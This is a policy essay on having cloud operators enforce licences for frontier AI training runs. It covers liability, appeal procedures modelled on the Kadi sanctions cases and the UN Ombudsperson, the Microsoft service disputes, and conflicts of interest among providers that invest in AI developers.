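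Fixed compliance costs are a bigger burden for small companies. A compliance team that costs $2 million a year is trivial for a company with $100 billion in revenue, but takes 4% of revenue at one with $50 million. The licensing body could provide free software for checking signatures, reserving allowances and filing reports, and let small operators share an approved verification service. Operators that share a service should still be responsible for the checks, because otherwise they would choose the most lenient service.

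A fine also can't deter a company that is unable to pay it. If an operator has $20 million in assets, a $280 million fine will cost its owners at most $20 million. With a 50% chance of detection, their expected loss is $10 million, against a profit of $28 million. The chips may be worth $1 billion, but lenders often have first claim on them. The agreement could require operators to carry insurance or post a bond before hosting a licensed run, and make managers personally liable for deliberate breaches.

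### Who pays when a run stops?

If an operator stops a licensed developer's run by mistake, the developer may lose weeks of work and sue for breach of contract. US sanctions law protects a company from such claims when it relies on the rules in good faith. English courts have also been sympathetic to banks. Jayesh Shah and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million after the bank delayed four of their transfers because it suspected money laundering. They lost in the High Court in 2012.

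An operator needs similar protection when it obeys an official order or follows the prescribed steps. The protection shouldn't cover every refusal described as caution. If an operator could lose $280 million by serving the wrong customer and nothing by refusing the right one, it would refuse at the slightest doubt. An operator that turned away a verified licensee without following the steps should still owe damages under its contract. This liability is separate from the customer's right to appeal against the licensing body's decision.

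Contracts could reduce the loss by requiring the operator to suspend access at first rather than end the rental, keep the saved copies of the model, and extend the term by the length of any mistaken stoppage. If an error in the register caused the stoppage, the licensing body should compensate both sides from a fund paid for by licence fees. Developers would bear most of the routine cost of checking through higher prices. Even the $200,000 investigation would add only 0.14% to a $140 million contract.

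The customer who lied should bear the largest share of the liability. OFAC can penalise a company that causes someone else to break sanctions. Aiotec, a German supplier of industrial equipment, agreed to pay $14.55 million for conspiring to have a US company sell a plastics plant indirectly to Iran (OFAC, 2024). But a developer using a false identity may leave behind only a company with no assets. A contractual promise to cover the operator's losses would then be worthless, so operators should ask new customers for a deposit, or for a guarantee from a parent company that they have confirmed exists.

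## What protection would a refused customer have, and should private firms hold this power?

Suppose a developer has reserved 32,500 H100s, and a week before training starts the operator says the run can't go ahead. The licensing body may have refused or withdrawn the licence. The operator may have mistaken a valid licence for an invalid one, or it may have found nothing wrong but preferred not to take the risk. The developer loses the reserved chips in all three cases, but has to complain to someone different in each.

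| Decision | Who should answer for it | Where the developer should go | What it could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licensing body refuses, suspends or withdraws a licence | The licensing body | An independent appeals panel, or a national court if a national regulator made the decision | A fresh decision, or the licence itself |
| The operator wrongly finds a licence invalid | The operator, unless the register was wrong | The licensing body on the same day, then the court or arbitrator named in the contract | Access to the chips, and damages for the delay |
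| The operator declines out of caution | The operator | The national regulator that supervises the operator | A written reason, and an order to supply as a last resort |

A developer can usually challenge a national regulator in that country's courts. An international agency is harder to sue, because international organisations generally have immunity from national courts. If an international agency issued the licences, the agreement would therefore need to create an appeals panel.

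Mistakes about a valid licence should be the easiest to correct, since the licensing body can confirm the licence within hours. Refusals made out of caution are the hardest to reverse, because companies are normally free to choose their customers. Banking is a limited exception in the EU, where consumers who are legally resident have a right to a basic payment account, although a bank must refuse if opening one would break money-laundering rules.

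A general right to rent a frontier-scale cluster would go too far, but a licence is of little use if every operator is afraid to honour it. An operator that refuses a licensed developer should have to give it a written reason. If several operators refuse the same developer without a good reason, the regulator could order one with spare chips to supply it at a normal price.

Banks often can't explain their refusals. In the United States, for example, a bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has reported a transaction as suspicious. A licensing body might need similar secrecy for a few days while it investigated a suspected front company. After that, the operator should have to tell the customer which of the three decisions the customer is facing.

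### Yassin Kadi's frozen money

The best-known legal fight over an international blacklist began in October 2001, when the United States asked the UN to list Yassin Kadi, a businessman living in Saudi Arabia, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. OFAC designated him on 12 October, a UN Security Council committee listed him on 17 October, and the EU ordered banks to freeze his money two days later. All three acted without showing him the evidence or asking for his side.

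Kadi sued in the EU's courts and lost in 2005, when a lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure carrying out a Security Council decision. The higher court disagreed, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat’s Funds* (2008). It said judges could examine the EU's own regulation without ruling on the UN resolution behind it, and that EU measures must respect fundamental rights wherever the instruction came from.

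The court accepted that the EU didn't have to warn Kadi beforehand, because a warning would have let him move his money. But it said the EU should have given him its reasons as soon as possible afterwards, which the EU never did. The court also found that the freeze was an unjustified restriction of his property rights, because he had no guarantee of being able to put his case. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct the procedure, noting that it might still prove justified.

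The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons, and the European Commission used it to keep Kadi on the list. Kadi sued again. The UN committee removed him in October 2012, nearly eleven years after listing him, but the case continued. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) upheld the cancellation of his second EU listing because the EU authorities hadn't substantiated the allegations.

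The second judgment requires the EU, when it applies a UN listing, to disclose at least the summary of reasons, let the person respond, and examine the response carefully and impartially. If the person goes to court, the authority has the burden of proving that its reasons are well founded. One sufficiently detailed and proven reason is enough to uphold a listing, even if the others fail.

The judgment also lets the authority ask to withhold evidence from the person for security reasons, but the authority can't refuse on those grounds to show it to the judges. If the judges agree to keep the evidence secret, they can consider giving the person a summary, and must decide how much weight the evidence deserves given that the person couldn't answer it. If the authority won't produce the evidence, the judges decide the case on the evidence they have.

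This last rule was a problem for the Commission, which had only the UN's summary. A national regulator could have the same problem if an international body told it to withdraw a licence but withheld the evidence. The agreement should therefore require the body to share its evidence with the regulator, and with the court if the developer sues. Otherwise a court might cancel the withdrawal because the regulator had no evidence to support it.

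### The UN Ombudsperson

In December 2009, while Kadi's second case was in progress, the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson whom people on this list can ask to examine their case. The Ombudsperson takes no instructions from any government, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024), and the current mandate runs until June 2027.

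Under the latest resolution (UN Security Council, 2024), the Ombudsperson first spends four months collecting information from governments and UN experts, then two months in discussion with the applicant, usually including a meeting. The Ombudsperson may extend each period by two months. The Ombudsperson then sends the sanctions committee, made up of the 15 governments on the Security Council, a report recommending whether to keep the person on the list or remove them.

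The Ombudsperson can't order a removal, but the committee's voting rule makes a recommendation to remove someone hard to reject. The sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the Ombudsperson's report, unless all 15 governments agree to keep them. A single government can ask the Security Council to decide, which keeps the sanctions in force for up to another 60 days. In May 2024 the United Nations said that the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

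By 26 September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases under this procedure, granting 71 requests and refusing 31, according to Malanjum (2024), then the Ombudsperson. The successful requests removed 66 people and 28 organisations from the list. Another removal followed in February 2025 (UN Security Council, 2025).

The 70% success rate doesn't measure how many listings were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply and the Ombudsperson considers whether there is enough reason to keep someone on the list today, not whether the committee was right at the start. Somebody who cut all ties with al-Qaida ten years ago may succeed even if the original listing was fair. The figures still show that a reviewer without the power to give orders can get governments to act.

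Malanjum also describes several weaknesses. In the two cases completed during the six months he covered, seven governments didn't answer his requests for information. The office had to negotiate its 23 arrangements for seeing classified or confidential material one government at a time. It didn't have full control of its staff, and the UN's shortage of money made it hard to arrange interviews with applicants. He received no new applications in those six months, and suggests that many listed people don't know his office exists.

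Review can also be slow. Yassine Chekkouri's case reached the committee on 23 June 2023, and the committee decided to remove him 14 months later, on 23 August 2024. Four of those months passed after the Ombudsperson had submitted his report. A developer would be much more likely to give up than to keep 32,500 H100s idle for 14 months, which would cost about $670 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

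The EU court held in 2013 that the UN procedure, even with its improvements, including the Ombudsperson, still didn't guarantee effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson also covers only one of the Security Council's lists. The United Nations' *Procedures for delisting* explains that people on the other lists have a separate procedure, which the Council created in July 2024.

### What a fair procedure would need

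A frozen bank account can stop someone from paying rent and medical bills, and being named as a terrorist ruins their reputation. A company that can't train its next model has a weaker claim to protection. But Kadi's co-claimant was a foundation, so the court's reasoning isn't limited to individuals. A start-up that loses its only training run may also not survive.

Governments also have a practical reason to offer a fair procedure. If the agreement lacked one, a court in Europe might cancel the national measure that carried out a refusal, leaving operators there free to supply the chips. The EU court gave the authorities three months to repair Kadi's listing. If a court instead cancelled a refusal at once, the customer could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in that time.

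The timetable below adapts the sanctions precedents to training licences. The time limits are suggestions.

| Requirement | Under UN and EU sanctions | For a training licence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | After the first listing, as soon as possible | Before a refusal; within 24 hours of a suspension |
| Reasons | Specific enough to answer, with a summary of secret evidence if possible | The same, and the licence term or safety finding at issue |
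| Deadline | About nine months for an Ombudsperson case, if each stage takes its standard time | Three days for a first review of a suspension; 30 days for a full decision |
| Independent reviewer | An Ombudsperson who recommends; EU judges who can cancel EU measures | A panel of judges with technical advisers, able to cancel a decision |
| Interim access | Money for basic expenses | Ordinary computing, existing services and safe storage of the partly trained model |

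The licensing body can hear a developer before refusing a new licence, because surprise would serve no purpose. But a developer that knew a suspension was coming could copy its partly trained model to another country, so the operator should stop the training run first and a hearing should follow within days.

The burden of proof should also differ between applying for a licence and losing one. A company normally has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and a developer applying for a training licence could reasonably have to show that its planned training is safe. Once the developer has a licence and has spent $70 million relying on it, the licensing body should have to prove its reasons for revoking it, as the EU had to in Kadi's case.

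Interim access is the most difficult requirement. If the developer could continue training during a 30-day appeal, it would complete a third of a 90-day run, and the outcome of the appeal might no longer matter much. The panel should therefore let a suspended run continue only when the dispute is clerical, such as a misspelt company name. In other cases, the developer could keep serving its existing users and run small experiments.

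Someone also has to pay to keep the chips reserved during an appeal. For 32,500 H100s, this costs about $1.6 million a day, or $47 million over 30 days. If the developer had to pay this even if it won, only the richest companies would appeal. The licensing body could cover the cost when it loses, which would also discourage it from suspending licences on weak evidence.

Governments may not accept a panel that can overrule them, particularly on evidence from their intelligence services. A fallback is to adapt the Ombudsperson's voting rule, so that a panel's decision would take effect after, say, ten days unless all the governments on the licensing body's board voted to block it. A developer's home government could then protect it by voting against the block, which may be too generous in a scheme meant to stop dangerous training. Allowing a two-thirds vote to block the decision would be a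 reasonable compromise.

### The case for using private companies

The practical arguments for private enforcement are strong. An operator can lock a customer out within minutes, whereas a regulator might first need a court order and then the operator's help to carry it out. Operators already control the machines and have contracts that let them suspend accounts. Any other enforcer would need its own way to cut off customers in every large data center, and many governments would find that more alarming than having cloud companies check licences.

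Cloud companies also have some experience with compliance. Interconnected, a technology blog, argued in 2023 that there are only a few important cloud providers, and that they are already good at compliance because banks are among their most demanding customers. Heim and colleagues add that cloud companies already have legal duties concerning child sexual abuse material and terrorist content.

The strongest objection to using cloud providers as enforcers is that each of their strengths also makes mistakes worse. A company that can cut off a customer in minutes can do so before anyone notices an error. The operator writes the suspension clauses in its contracts, and a small developer can't negotiate them. Because there are so few large clouds, a developer that two or three of them distrust may have nowhere else to go.

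These objections are strongest when the operator itself decides whether to cut off a customer. Having a company carry out an official shutdown order quickly doesn't make the order more dangerous, as long as the developer can appeal. An operator acting on its own suspicion needs tighter limits. For example, it could be allowed to pause a run for 24 hours, then be required to restore access unless the licensing body extended the pause.

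### The case against

Cloud company managers are unelected and owe their duties to shareholders. Supporters of private enforcement can answer that the same is true of airlines and banks, which apply rules made by legislatures. That comparison supports letting cloud companies check licences, but not letting them refuse a properly licensed project because they consider it too risky, since that refusal wouldn't rest on a public decision.

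Accountability is also weaker, because citizens can invoke constitutional rights against a government but, in most countries, have fewer rights against a company. A government could exploit this by hinting that it wants an operator to drop a customer, then denying that it made any decision. Operators should therefore have to record every request from officials, formal or informal, to refuse or suspend a customer, and send the record to the appeals panel if the customer complains.

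Foreign customers have particular reason to worry. A US rule proposed in January 2024 would have let the government order a cloud provider to close a foreign customer's account. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected other governments to be wary of that power unless they clearly understood how Washington would use it. French AI experts had warned President Macron that such rules could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing the development of AI elsewhere.

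The third objection is that operators would watch their customers more closely and pass some of what they learned to the authorities. Even with strict limits on usage data, the operator would know a lot about a customer's plans. Allison and Triolo suggest a lighter arrangement, in which developers report their training runs to their own governments and cloud companies only confirm that the developers have reported. This would keep the sensitive details from the operator and from foreign governments. But it would cover only customers known to be training, so the operator would still need some metering to find the others.

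Private companies seem suited to checking licences, measuring computation and carrying out orders, but they are poorly suited to judging whether a model is too dangerous to train or whether a government's evidence is good enough. A licensing agreement can leave those judgements to public bodies, though operators will still have some discretion because they must decide whether to examine an unusual order more closely.

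### Two disputes over Microsoft's services

In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft disputed the wider claim that it had cut off the court, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", but didn't say in that statement who had disconnected him. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

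These public accounts still don't show whether Microsoft acted on an order, on its own reading of the sanctions, or at the court's request. A signed notice stating who decided what, and when, would have settled the question. A refused developer would need to distinguish between roughly the same possibilities. The case also damaged trust beyond the one mailbox, since other public bodies in Europe had to consider whether the same thing could happen to them.

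Microsoft acted on its own rules in the second case. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. A review it published in May had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken those terms, but after the August report it ordered another review.

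On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's files.

Microsoft found enough evidence for a decision in the kind of records that any operator has, which is encouraging for the design of licence checks. But it acted only after journalists told it where to look, and its earlier review had missed the problem. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved its data within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud, so one provider's refusal may have achieved little.

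Critics of the surveillance welcomed the decision, but the company made it, not a court or regulator. A company that can withdraw services from a military unit for a reason many people support could also withdraw them from a university or newspaper for a worse reason. Neither dispute involved AI training, and a powerful state isn't a typical refused customer. But both disputes show that large cloud companies already make such decisions about public bodies, without any common procedure.

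### Providers that compete with their customers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply computing power to AI developers, own shares in some of them and build models that compete with the rest. The table gives a date for each figure because later funding rounds change the percentages.

| Company | Investments in developers | Its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic | MAI |
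| Amazon | $8 billion committed to Anthropic by November 2024; agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI | Nova |
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 | Gemini |

Microsoft valued its OpenAI stake at about $135 billion in October 2025. A 1% change in that value is $1.35 billion, almost ten times the $140 million rent for a 90-day run. Microsoft could therefore gain more by delaying one of OpenAI's rivals than by serving it, if the delay improved OpenAI's prospects even slightly. If OpenAI's own licence looked doubtful, Microsoft would have an incentive to keep serving it.

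Nobody has shown that a cloud provider has used customer checks to hinder a rival. A provider known for sabotaging its customers would soon lose them, and all three companies do sell computing power to competitors. But a licence check would give a provider an excuse that it lacks today. It could hold up a rival's order for two weeks "pending verification", and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the provider was being cautious or obstructing a competitor.

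Competition authorities have examined the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, but not whether those cloud companies should check licences. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff reported in January 2025 that the partnerships could give cloud companies access to developers' sensitive technical and business information, and that developers had to spend much of the investment they received on their partners' cloud services. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 and 2025 that the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic didn't qualify for investigation under its merger rules.

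Heim and colleagues expected oversight by compute providers to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would cover only the largest providers and customers. That is reassuring for ordinary cloud users, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest, which arises among those same few large companies. Interconnected, by contrast, predicted that new duties would strengthen the biggest clouds and pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI had themselves promoted customer checks.

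The telephone industry offers a precedent for dealing with this. BT owned most of the local network that its British competitors needed to reach their customers. In 2006, under commitments to the regulator Ofcom, it set up a separate division, Openreach, to supply them on the same terms as BT's own businesses. Ten years later Ofcom concluded that BT still had too much influence over Openreach's decisions, and in 2018 Openreach became a legally separate company within the BT group. Internal separation can help, but a regulator may have to keep strengthening it.

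Having separate compliance staff check licences would be a start. They should have no access to the company's model developers, and their pay shouldn't depend on sales or on the value of the company's investments. Operators should also have to process orders within a fixed time, so that they can't delay a rival indefinitely. The licensing body could compare how quickly each operator approves its partners' licences and its competitors', but with a few dozen licences a year, anything short of blatant favouritism would take a long time to detect.

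When an operator owns a significant share of the customer or of one of the customer's direct competitors, the licensing body should make the final decision. This would apply to almost every large order at Microsoft, Amazon or Google, so the body would need enough staff to decide these cases within a day or two. The cloud company would supply the records and carry out the decision.
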